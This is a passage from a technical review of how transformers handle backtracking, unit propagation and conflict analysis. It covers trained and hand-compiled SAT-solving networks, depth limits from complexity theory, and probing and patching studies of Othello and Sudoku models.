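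Retrieving facts from a long context is also unreliable. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this with a transformer that had to decide whether it had visited all the children of a node in a tree. When the record of visits was scattered through the context, accuracy fell roughly as *r*^*k*, where *r* is the reliability of one look-up and *k* is the number of children. A network with 99% reliable look-ups would therefore get all 64 children right only about 53% of the time. The causes of a failure would presumably be hard to reconstruct for the same reason if they were spread over many earlier steps.

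Training can also build an exclusion into the weights if it holds in every problem. A Sudoku network, for example, could learn that when two cells in a row are limited to the same two digits, no other cell in that row can contain them. It could then apply this exclusion before any guess in the current puzzle had failed. Testing the network on a new random SAT formula with shuffled letter names largely rules out this explanation, because the weights can't already contain a clause specific to that formula. Some systems, such as *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *CDRL* (2026), keep nogoods in ordinary software outside the network, so their success is not evidence that the network stores any.

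### Transformers trained on solver records

Training a transformer on records of solver runs often leaves conflict analysis to other software. Phua and colleagues trained transformers with about 6 million parameters on 5,000 records of a backtracking solver. The formulas were 3-SAT, with three literals per clause and 50 variables. Ordinary software did the propagation, exposed any conflicts and carried out the jumps, while the transformer chose the guesses and decided whether to continue or go back. Without the software, every model solved almost none of the formulas.

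The decision to go back needed only the current state, because the software had already exposed any contradiction. But the input contained every earlier step, and the transformer came to depend on them. When Phua and colleagues presented the same state after two different histories, the transformer preferred the same action only 71% of the time. It solved 16.5% of formulas with the history present and 4.8% without it. They trained another version with an attention mask that hid earlier steps. This version chose the same action in every pair, and it solved 93.4% of formulas when they removed the history.

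The mask suits DPLL, which needs only the current state. It would hinder clause learning, because a learned clause is history that should affect later decisions, and the mask blocks it unless something writes it into the current state. The 71% figure also complicates the control run described earlier, because a network that behaves differently after a conflict may just be reacting to irrelevant history. To suggest a learned clause, the difference would have to be specific, with x4 ruled out when x2 is true and left open when x2 is false.

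Other training methods remove the failures or use them only to teach recovery. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) trains a model to choose guesses for a CDCL solver and deletes from the training records every guess that the solver later undid. The remaining examples are cleaner but include no failed guesses. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) instead turns branches that a checker has rejected into examples of recovery. It lists several earlier systems trained on search records, including Stream of Search and Self-Backtracking. Stream of Search writes out depth-first and breadth-first searches as text, and Self-Backtracking gives the model an explicit backtrack action. A plain record of depth-first search contains no conflict analysis, so a network trained on it would have to develop the analysis by itself.

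### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often backtrack. No published experiment seems to show a transformer analysing a failure internally and reusing the result in a different branch, whether the model was trained on solver records or on language. Most of the interpretability work has found signals for *when* a model backtracks.

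Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed a direction by averaging the model's activations shortly before it backtracked and subtracting its overall average. Adding this direction to the activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. The direction worked best when they computed it from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. So the model seems to contain a signal related to backtracking well before it writes these words.

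Ward and colleagues also computed the direction from the base model, which had no reasoning training. This version made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the original did, but it never made the base model backtrack. The direction was often present when the reasoning model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did, so they concluded that it was only one part of the mechanism. Even a signal that tracked backtracking perfectly would not identify which guess had failed. Conflict analysis requires that information, and their experiments did not test for it.

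"Wait" can also mean several things. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found internal features that raise or lower the probability of the word. They linked these features to restarting, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking, only some of which involve withdrawing a guess.

Double-checking seems to be very common. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. In about 87% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, usually several times. They then asked the models to rate their confidence after each proposal, and found a direction in the activations that separated high ratings from low ones. Subtracting this direction raised the probability that the next word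 would be a backtracking word by 0.36 to 0.42, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.22 to 0.34. Low confidence can therefore cause backtracking without any specific conflict. However, they tested only points where a model had just proposed an answer, so a model that withdraws a guess halfway through its working might use a different mechanism.

Reversals also occur in models that write no intermediate text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, which passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and read off its preferred answer after each of 30 passes. In 32% of cases, it preferred one answer for at least three passes and then settled on another. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. This pattern resembles the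 sudden reversal expected at a conflict, but a slow drift from one answer to another would also meet this criterion. Multiple-choice questions don't involve a chain of guesses, so the experiment can't show whether a reversal removes only what depended on the abandoned guess. Cui and Ye also didn't test whether the model stores the failure and uses it later.

A model can benefit from its failures without learning clauses. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses an idealised model that keeps failed attempts in its context. Each time the model identifies a step as wrong, that step's score falls by a fixed amount, but only where it follows the same preceding steps. If the model often finds the earliest wrong step, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. If it can find errors only in the second half of an *n*-step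 solution, its chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for 2^(*n*/2) attempts.

In the worked example, this rule would lower the score of x3 after x1 and x5. It would cover the 32 assignments that contain all three guesses, and would stop applying if the model changed x5. A model could follow the theory perfectly and still have nothing like "not x2, or not x4". The penalty also only makes the step less likely, whereas a learned clause forbids the combination.

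Real models don't reliably do even this. Wolf and colleagues counted how many failed attempts on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, repeatedly resumed from steps the model had already rejected. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the share was 83% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 44% for a 14-billion-parameter one. With random sampling, it fell to 48% and 28%. *LongReasonArena* (2025) reports that QwQ, a reasoning model, similarly kept returning to paths it had already explored in word-search puzzles.

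The closest thing to conflict analysis is in written reasoning. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) includes a 3-SAT trace that follows a conflict back to a guess. According to the trace, setting letter 6 to true makes one clause require letter 1 to be true and another require it to be false, so the model next tries setting letter 6 to false. This explanation is incomplete. Each clause has three literals, so letter 6 can force letter 1 only if the third literal is already false, and the trace doesn't include what made it false. A permanent rule that letter 6 must be false might therefore exclude valid solutions. The model uses the explanation to choose its retry, but the trace doesn't show the explanation being reused in another branch.

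There is better evidence that rejecting a hypothesis has a lasting effect on a model's reasoning. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B into trees of hypotheses and results, using logic-grid puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game (combine four numbers to make 24). On all three tasks, the model returned to branches it had rejected far less often than to branches it had abandoned without rejecting. After wrongly rejecting a good branch, it typically spent 37.5% of its tokens elsewhere. But it sometimes derived new results from a hypothesis it had already rejected.

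A solver can avoid a rejected branch without learning a clause, for example by only crossing off x3 after guessing x1 and x5. To show that Qwen3-8B had learned the reason for a failure, Li and colleagues would have needed to test whether it avoided the same combination under a different hypothesis.

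## A transformer built by hand to run a SAT procedure, and the limit set by depth

With most networks, researchers have to infer the algorithm from the traces it leaves in the activations. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it would run DPLL, the solver that goes back one guess at a time. Because the algorithm is known, researchers can work out which traces the activations must contain and check whether interpretability tools find them.

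### One clause as numbers

For a formula with *p* variables, the network uses vectors with 2*p* entries, one for each literal. A clause's vector has a 1 for each literal the clause contains. Two more vectors describe the partial assignment. One marks the literals that are true so far, and the other marks those that are not yet false.

Take four letters and the clause "not x1, or x2, or not x3", when x1 is true and x2 is false:

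| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | not x1 | not x2 | not x3 | not x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True so far | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not yet false | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dot product of two rows is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The dot product of the clause and "true so far" is 0, so nothing satisfies the clause yet. The dot product of the clause and "not yet false" is 1, so only one literal is left and it has to be true. To find that literal, the network takes the clause's vector, subtracts 1 from both entries of every variable that already has a value, and replaces negative numbers with 0. The only 1 that remains is at "not x3".

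| Values so far | Literals true | Literals not yet false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 true | 0 | 2 | Nothing to deduce |
| x1 true, x2 false | 0 | 1 | x3 must be false |
| x1 true, x2 false, x3 true | 0 | 0 | Conflict |
| x1 true, x2 false, x3 false | 1 | 1 | Satisfied |

The last row also has one literal that is not yet false, but the subtraction removes it because x3 already has a value. The forced-value neuron described earlier used a penalty on true literals for the same purpose.

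Attention lets the network check every clause at once. A head at the latest position scores each clause by the negative of its dot product, so it attends to the clauses with the fewest matches. The first token of the input has a fixed score of −0.5. When the head checks for satisfaction, a clause with no true literals scores 0, while a satisfied clause scores −1 or less. The head therefore attends to the first token and outputs 1 only if every clause is satisfied. Otherwise, it outputs 0. A second head uses the "not yet false" vector to detect conflicts. A third gives the first token a score of −1.5, so if there is no conflict, it picks out the clauses with exactly one literal left. A feedforward block then does the subtraction.

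This description assumes that a head attends only to its top-scoring positions. Real attention always gives the others a little weight, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the scores by a large constant. When the constant was too small, the network made mistakes, especially on formulas with more letters.

### Guesses in the text

The network has seven layers. The first three mostly locate markers in the text, and the fourth builds the vectors for the clauses and the current assignment. The fifth runs the three checks, and the rest of the network determines the output. The network writes "satisfiable" if every clause is satisfied. At a conflict, it writes a backtrack marker, or "unsatisfiable" if there is no guess left to undo. Otherwise, it writes a forced literal if there is one, and if not, a guess marker followed by an unset literal. After a backtrack marker, it copies its previous attempt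 up to the last guess and then writes the opposite of that guess, without a guess marker.

One of Pan and colleagues' examples has six clauses:

- not x1, or not x2, or not x4
- not x1, or x3, or x4
- not x1, or not x2, or not x3
- x1, or not x2, or not x4
- x1, or x2, or not x4
- x1, or not x2, or x4

Suppose the network guesses that x2 and x1 are true. The first clause forces x4 to be false, and the third forces x3 to be false. Layer 5 finds both deductions in the same pass, but the network writes only one, say that x4 is false. In the next pass, the second clause forces x3 to be true while the third still forces it to be false, so either value leads to a conflict. The network goes back, makes x1 false, and runs into another conflict over x4. It then makes x2 false, guesses that x3 and x4 are true, and deduces that x1 is true, which gives a solution.

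So each pass through the layers does one round of propagation, and the text carries the result to the next pass.

Pan and colleagues prove that for up to *p* letters and *c* clauses, a network of this kind can decide every 3-SAT formula in at most *p* · 2^(*p*+1) written steps. It needs 7 layers with 5 heads each. Its embedding width grows in proportion to *p*, and its number of parameters grows with *p*². For 20 letters, the bound is about 42 million steps. On their random formulas, the network never needed more than 8*p* · 2^(0.08*p*) steps, or about 485 for 20 letters, which suggests that propagation made most of the guessing unnecessary.

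They also compiled the construction into a working network, which answered correctly on all 51 test sets. Each set had 2,000 formulas of a single size, between 4 and 20 letters. Some formulas came in pairs that differed by one literal, with one satisfiable and the other not, so surface statistics would not have helped.

### Training on the same kind of text

Pan and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers, with 70 and 160 million parameters, to write solutions in this format. Each training set had 500,000 formulas, with either 6 to 10 letters or 11 to 15. On new formulas in the same size range, the models gave the right verdict at least 99.1% of the time, even when a different method had generated the formulas. In 86% to 99% of cases, every step they wrote was valid. The transformers that Phua and colleagues trained needed outside software for the propagation, but they worked on larger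 formulas and learned from far fewer examples.

Accuracy fell steeply on formulas with more letters than those in training. Unfamiliar names don't explain the drop, because Pan and colleagues had shuffled the letters so that all twenty appeared in training. They see the drop as consistent with their theorem, since the construction also needs a bigger network for more letters. But the theorem only proves that a network of a certain size is enough, and a single compiled network handled every number of letters from 4 to 20. The trained models may have been big enough for a procedure that they failed to learn.

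### What a compiled network can test

From layer 4 of the compiled network, a linear probe should be able to read the literals of each clause at the token that ends it, and the current assignment at the latest token. From layer 5, it should also be able to read the forced literals, including those the network has not written. It should be able to distinguish guesses from deductions, but only because the text marks them. The network does not record which clause forced a value, and it learns no new clauses, so a probe that seems to find either is computing the information itself.

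Patching should give equally clear results. In the four-letter example, changing x2 from false to unset in the layer 4 assignment vector should remove "not x3" from layer 5. The patch could change the next token, but the following pass would rebuild the vector from the text and set x2 to false again. To keep x2 unset, a researcher would have to edit the text.

*Tracr* (2023), which introduced an earlier compiler for transformers, recommends this kind of calibration. It compares current interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. Even known programs can be hard to recover from a transformer's weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct programs from weights that Tracr had compiled. The model reproduced just over 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of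 its reconstructions behaved like the originals.

Compiled networks are also easier to read than trained ones, because each quantity keeps its own dimensions from layer to layer. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, found signs that trained networks rotate their representations between layers, so a probe that works on one layer may fail on the next unless the researcher corrects for the rotation. A tool that fails on a compiled network is therefore unlikely to be reliable on a trained one, though a tool that works on a compiled network may still fail on a trained one.

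A compiled network is no evidence about what training produces. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) gives weights for BERT, a 12-layer transformer, that apply one round of if-then rules per layer and solve every puzzle needing up to ten rounds. But as Pan and colleagues point out, transformers trained on such puzzles failed on puzzles of the same size from a different distribution, so training had not produced the correct solution even though one existed. Phua and colleagues similarly found that a small network given only the current state learned almost perfectly when to backtrack, while their transformers came to depend on irrelevant history.

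### Why depth limits propagation

The BERT construction uses one layer for each round of propagation, so it cannot finish problems that need more rounds than it has layers. A cleverer design might need fewer layers, but complexity theory suggests that no fixed number is enough for every problem.

The argument uses *Horn clauses*, which have at most one literal without a "not". Rules such as "if p and q, then r" are Horn clauses. *On Theoretical Complexity and Boolean Satisfiability* (2021) gives the standard proof that a formula made only of Horn clauses is satisfiable exactly when unit propagation finds no conflict. Propagation can therefore decide these formulas without guessing, so any limit on deciding them is also a limit on propagation.

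Deciding whether a Horn formula is satisfiable is *P-complete*. This means that every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, translates easily into a Horn formula. A machine that could solve all Horn formulas in a few parallel steps could do the same for everything in P, and most complexity theorists doubt that this is possible.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers is a machine of that kind. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that it can solve only problems in TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are on. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no such transformer can solve every Horn formula.

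This conclusion assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which nobody has proved. The proof also limits each number in the network to about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, though *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision. The network must also answer in one pass, without reading its own output. The limit applies only to exact answers on arbitrarily large inputs, so a real network could still solve every Horn formula up to some size, or most formulas of any size.

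One depth limit holds without any unproved assumption, but it matters little in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) explains that a decoder with *L* layers cannot apply a chain of *L* functions once the prompt is long enough. For a two-layer network whose heads, dimensions and bits multiply to 1,000, the limit applies only once the prompt reaches 10^768 tokens.

### Shortcuts, recurrence and written steps

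Some long chains can be followed in fewer layers than they have steps. If every rule has a single premise, as in "x1 implies x2", propagation means checking whether a path leads from one fact to another. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, describe a transformer that first records which facts are one link apart, then joins those links to find facts up to two apart, then four, then eight. By their count, 32 layers are enough for 128 facts and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. But for *n* facts, the construction needs *n*³ blank tokens as workspace, which is about two million for 128 facts.

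A researcher could distinguish this doubling method from ordinary propagation. Along a chain of eight links, ordinary propagation settles the fifth fact three rounds before the eighth, while doubling settles both in the third round. A network using the doubling method would also represent "x1 leads to x4" before x1 was assigned a value.

The shortcut fails when rules have two premises. If r needs both p and q, knowing that p can lead to r is not enough. The network would have to record which combinations of facts lead to r, and there may be exponentially many. For Horn formulas in general, even a number of layers that grows as a power of log *n* is too few, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm.

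The same limit applies to a network that repeats its layers. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that with enough blank tokens and a number of repeats that grows as a power of log *n*, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class of problems with fast parallel algorithms. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that results of this kind barely depend on the type of attention or the width of the network. So to follow every Horn chain, a recurrent network probably has to run longer as the chains grow. One round per pass would be enough if the network could make as many passes as the chain has links.

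Written steps can also make up for limited depth. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer of constant depth that writes *T* steps can simulate any circuit with *T* gates. But the number of steps has to grow with the problem, and Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper shows that log *n* steps are not enough to solve problems outside TC⁰. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) adds that if the written steps are erased, accuracy falls back to what a single pass can achieve, however the model was trained. The model therefore has to write out part of any sufficiently long deduction, and researchers can read that part.

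Experiments suggest that depth matters at practical sizes too. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track a running product of permutations, a task that also has a doubling shortcut. Each doubling of the length a network could handle required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their construction that needs the fewest layers.

Vompa and Tammet trained transformers on Horn-clause problems with up to 30 facts and chains of up to six steps, then tested them on up to 60 facts and twelve steps. In random problems, the number of times a fact appears helps to predict whether it is provable, so they added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers to make such cues less useful. With enough layers, networks that answered directly came close to the accuracy of networks that wrote out their steps, including on problems with more facts than in training.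 But chains longer than those in training still required written steps. An eight-layer network that did one round of propagation per layer would run out of layers before twelve steps, but adding layers did not remove the problem, so these networks had probably not learned a round of propagation that they could repeat.

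## The constraint circuit found in a Sudoku-solving transformer

Unlike Vompa and Tammet's networks, a transformer trained on Sudoku seems to have learned a round of propagation that it can repeat by writing down one deduction at a time. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Roman Kniazev and Nathanaël Fijalkow traced how this network fills a cell that has only one possible digit left, and found attention heads that rule out digits and neurons that pick the cell. Their methods come from earlier work on the board game Othello, which found that a network tracked a board it had never seen.

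### From Othello boards to Sudoku options

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move from the moves so far. The training data contained only the names of squares, such as A4, without the rules or any picture of the board. After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it.

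They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because of the labels. Othello-GPT represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. With those labels, linear probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 35% on an untrained network.

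Nanda and colleagues also used the probes to edit the network's representation of the board. Adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activations made the network predict moves as if the player about to move owned that square. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, its predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several other language models and found that, in some cases, the models could match moves to board positions with up to 99% accuracy without learning from labelled pairs.

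A representation that a network uses may not explain everything the network does. From about halfway through a game, Othello-GPT sometimes computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Nanda and colleagues suspected that it relied on simpler rules once few squares were empty, although editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves.

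Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, looked for something closer to propagation. They trained a transformer on the clues of a Sudoku followed by the remaining cells, in the order a solver had filled them. To test whether the model kept track of the options for each cell, they made it fill a particular cell next and compared its highest-scoring digits with the same number of options the solver still allowed there. The overlap was 93% when 35 cells were full and 99% when 75 were. For a cell with two to five options, digits picked at random would overlap by only 22% to 56%.

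The model's scores therefore favoured the right digits. But the solver supplied the number of options, so the test can't show whether the model itself separates possible digits from impossible ones. A model that had only learned how likely each digit was could pass it. The test also uses only the model's output, so it doesn't show how the network arrives at these scores.

### The model and its training text

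Shah and colleagues used only puzzles that their solver could finish without guessing. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, kept the same architecture, with 8 layers and 42 million parameters, but trained it on records that included guesses and dead ends. Their solver applies only the simplest rules. When these run out, it guesses, and if the guess fails, it tries another digit in the same cell. The transformer learned to write such records and solved 98.9% of random puzzles without outside software. These puzzles need little search, since in 99.8% of them one well-chosen guess is enough for the simple rules to finish the grid.

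Kniazev and Fijalkow adopted this method and architecture, and trained on 2.7 million puzzles. In their records, each placement is a single token, such as "row 7, column 4 is 5", and other tokens mark the end of the clues, the start of a guess and a failed branch. Their solver works in a fixed order of priority:

1. If any cell has one option left (a *naked single*), it fills all such cells, in random order.
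2. Otherwise, if some digit has only one possible place left in a row, column or box (a *hidden single*), it writes the digit there.
3. Otherwise, it guesses in one of the cells with the fewest options.

Giannoulis and colleagues had rewarded their model for every valid next move. Kniazev and Fijalkow used ordinary next-token training, in which only the recorded move counts as correct. Their model completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles and filled 98.4% of cells correctly.

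### Digits in groups rather than cells

Following the Othello work, Kniazev and Fijalkow first looked for the contents of each cell. They trained linear probes on the activations at the marker that ends the clues, using 5,120 puzzles, and tested them on another 1,280. When the probes for cell contents did poorly, they tried probes for options, and then for the presence of a digit anywhere in a row, column or box. A "group" here means any of the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

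| What the probes read | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | 81 | About 80% |
| Whether a digit is an option for a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a digit is present in a group | 243 | 100% |

The score for options counts a cell as correct only if all nine digits are right. The option probes reached 100% in layers 4 to 6 but got worse in the last layer, while the group probes stayed accurate.

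Sudoku's rules make it sensible for the network to store the board by row, column and box. A 5 can't go in a cell if there is already one anywhere in that cell's row, so the network doesn't need to store where in the row the 5 is. In Othello, the exact position of each disc affects which discs a move will flip, so tracking individual squares is more useful for Othello-GPT.

A digit is an option for an empty cell exactly when the cell's row, column and box all lack it. One sentence in the paper gets this backwards and excludes a digit that is absent from the row, column or box. The digits in those three groups don't determine a cell's contents in the same way, because all three can contain a 5 in some other position while the cell is empty. This could explain why linear probes for contents did badly, though non-linear probes or different labels might do better, as they did for Othello-GPT.

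A score of 100% for groups is also less impressive than it looks. Whether row 7 contains a 5 is the sum of nine yes/no facts about the clues, at most one of which is true, so a network that simply added up its clue tokens might make much of this information available to a linear probe. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both measured probe accuracy on an untrained network, but Kniazev and Fijalkow report no such baseline.

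However, training seems to have changed the representation. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed when applied to later layers, but probes trained on layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly throughout that range. The network also updates the representation as it fills the grid. When the researchers applied the group probes to later points in the solution, accuracy fell towards zero, but only because the probes' thresholds had been set on much emptier grids. In layers 4 to 7, the probes' scores still separated present digits from absent ones almost perfectly.

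### Why the cosines are near one third and two thirds

Each option probe's weight vector is a direction in the residual stream. Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated the cosines between the vectors for the same digit in different cells. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the network stores digits by group, the rules of Sudoku determine what the cosines should be.

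Suppose the network has one vector for "row 7 lacks a 5", another for "column 4 lacks a 5" and a third for the box where they meet, box 8. All three statements have to be true for 5 to be an option, so a probe can add up the three signals and check that none is missing. Its vector is then

option(7,4) = row 7 + column 4 + box 8

If the group vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, this sum has a squared length of 3. The cell in row 7, column 1 has the vector row 7 + column 1 + box 7. The two sums have only "row 7" in common, so their dot product is 1 and their cosine is 1/(√3 × √3), or 1/3. The cell in row 7, column 5 shares both row 7 and box 8, so its cosine is 2/3. Two different cells can't share all three groups, because a row and a column meet in only one cell.

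Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33 and 0.65 in layer 6, which fits well, but a network that stored every clue separately would give nearly the same numbers. Its probe would add up the clue vectors for the 20 other cells where a 5 would rule out the option. Two cells in the same row but different boxes share 7 of those 20, which gives a cosine of 0.35 if the clue vectors are perpendicular. Two cells in the same row and box share 13, which gives 0.65.

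The two explanations differ most for cells that share no group but lie in the same *band* (three boxes side by side) or *stack* (three boxes one above another):

| What the two cells share | Predicted, one vector per group | Predicted, one vector per clue | Measured in layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Column and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Row only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
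| Column only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Box only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Only a band | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Only a stack | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| None of these | 0 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The last three rows support group vectors. In layer 3, the cosine for cells that share only a stack is still 0.24, so the network may start with something closer to separate clues and combine them into groups by the middle layers. Both predictions are simplified. The probes' training labels could also affect the cosines, since cells in the same row tend to lose an option together. Measuring the same cosines in an untrained network would show how large that effect is.

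### Making the network treat a digit as used

Kniazev and Fijalkow patched the group directions to test whether the network uses them. Suppose the network is about to write a 5 in row 7, column 4. They took its activations before this move and changed them to match those from a state in which the 5 was already in place, but only along three directions: "5 is in row 7", "5 is in column 4" and "5 is in box 8". If the network uses these directions, the change should stop it from writing the 5.

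They repeated this for 300 puzzle states and measured the change in the move's *logit*, its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The average logit was 16.8 without the patch. Patching lowered it by up to 24.8, most in the middle layers, and changed the network's top choice in at least 95% of cases at every layer.

However, the patch also lowered the logit by 14.0, 8.7 and 15.1 in the three earliest layers Kniazev and Fijalkow tested. These layers come before the probes find a stable representation, so it is unclear what the patch changed in them. The early directions might be sums of clue tokens, in which case the patch would act like extra clues that later layers process normally. Or the patch might disrupt the network. A standard check is to make changes of the same size along random directions, but they don't report doing this.

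There is some evidence that the patch did not simply disrupt the network. The network's new top choice was legal on the original board 73% to 76% of the time in the middle layers, where the patch had the most effect, and 69% to 72% of the time in the earliest layers. Shah and colleagues roughly estimate that a puzzle has at least 50 empty cells with two to five options each. Perhaps 100 to 250 of the 729 placements are therefore legal, so a random choice would be legal 14% to 34% of the time. But a legal placement can still be wrong, so this doesn't show that the network went on solving the puzzle correctly.

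The patch could also act directly on the output. The vectors that the output matrix uses to score placements are also organised by group. Vectors for the same digit in the same row, for example, have a cosine of 0.2, while those for unrelated placements are nearly perpendicular. Moving the activations along "5 is in row 7" could therefore lower the scores of 5s in that row without any later head or neuron using the direction. To tell these routes apart, a researcher could make the same patch while holding the later components' outputs at their original values.

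### Heads that suppress used digits

Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one part of the grid, such as a box, a band or a stack. Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated how these heads' output directly changes the score of each placement. For example, if a head covers three columns and one column already contains a 5, the head lowers the score of 5 in every cell of that column and slightly raises it in the other two. If the column has no 5, the head raises the score of 5 there.

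Lowering the scores applies the rule that a column can't contain two 5s. Raising them fits the rule that every column must contain a 5, but it might only be a side effect of how the network balances its scores.

They then replaced the output of three heads with its average over many puzzles, and measured the logits of illegal placements:

| Area the head covers | Change in that area | Change in a similar area |
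|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Centre box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head therefore suppresses illegal moves in its own area, as expected of a component that applies a constraint. The comparison with a similar area makes it unlikely that the effects come from general damage to the model. But the effects are modest, probably because several heads often cover the same area and the others continue to suppress the move. A score increase of 0.94 to 1.69 makes an illegal move about 2.6 to 5.4 times as likely, relative to moves whose scores haven't changed. Kniazev and Fijalkow removed only three of the 64 heads and did not explain how a head selects the positions it attends to.

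### Ninety-one neurons that choose a cell

Before the last layer's feedforward block runs, the network has mostly worked out which digit belongs in each naked single. Across more than a million such cells, the right digit already had the highest score of the nine in 98.77% of cases. The network still has to choose which cell to fill.

Kniazev and Fijalkow searched this block's 3,456 neurons for any that respond when a particular cell has one option left. For each neuron and cell, they compared the neuron's average activation in that situation with its highest average for any other number of options. In most cases the difference was near zero, but 91 neurons stood out. Together they cover the whole grid, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other 10.

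Like the forced-value neuron described earlier, these neurons rely on other components to select the digit. When the neuron for row 7, column 4 activates, it raises the scores of all nine digits in that cell by almost exactly the same amount and barely affects other cells. If 5 already had the highest score in the cell, it still does, and it now also scores higher than placements elsewhere on the board.

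To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 states with two naked singles and replaced the activation of one cell's neuron (or pair of neurons) with its average. The logit of the right digit in that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability by 0.59. In the other cell, the right digit's logit rose by 0.66. The solver fills naked singles in random order, so the network normally divides its probability about evenly between the two cells. With the activation replaced, it filled the other cell.

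The paper also gives 3.00 as the average boost from one of these neurons. That number comes from the neuron's output weights, so it is presumably the boost per unit of activation. An activation of about 3.8 would then account for the fall of 11.4.

The ablation shows that these neurons help to choose the cell, but they might be responding to the network's confidence in a digit rather than to the number of options. Hidden singles could distinguish these explanations. If row 7 has only one possible place for a 5, the digit is certain even though the cell may have several other options. A neuron that counts options should stay off, while one that measures confidence should activate. Kniazev and Fijalkow's averages don't settle this, because they combine hidden singles with many cells whose digit is uncertain.

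### One deduction per token

Suppose row 7 contains 1, 3 and 9, column 4 contains 2, 6 and 9, and the box where they meet contains 4, 7 and 8. The heads lower the scores of these eight digits for the cell at row 7, column 4, which leaves 5. The neuron for that cell activates, and the network writes "row 7, column 4 is 5". On the next pass, the heads can read this token along with the clues and rule out 5 in the rest of the row, column and box, which may leave another cell with one option.

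Because the neurons are in the last layer, the repetition has to happen in the text, as it does in the network that Pan and colleagues built by hand. The probes are consistent with this, since their options are the digits left after applying the rules once to the current board. The experiments did not test for a second round of deductions within a single pass, so they can't show whether options disappear in the expected order from layer to layer.

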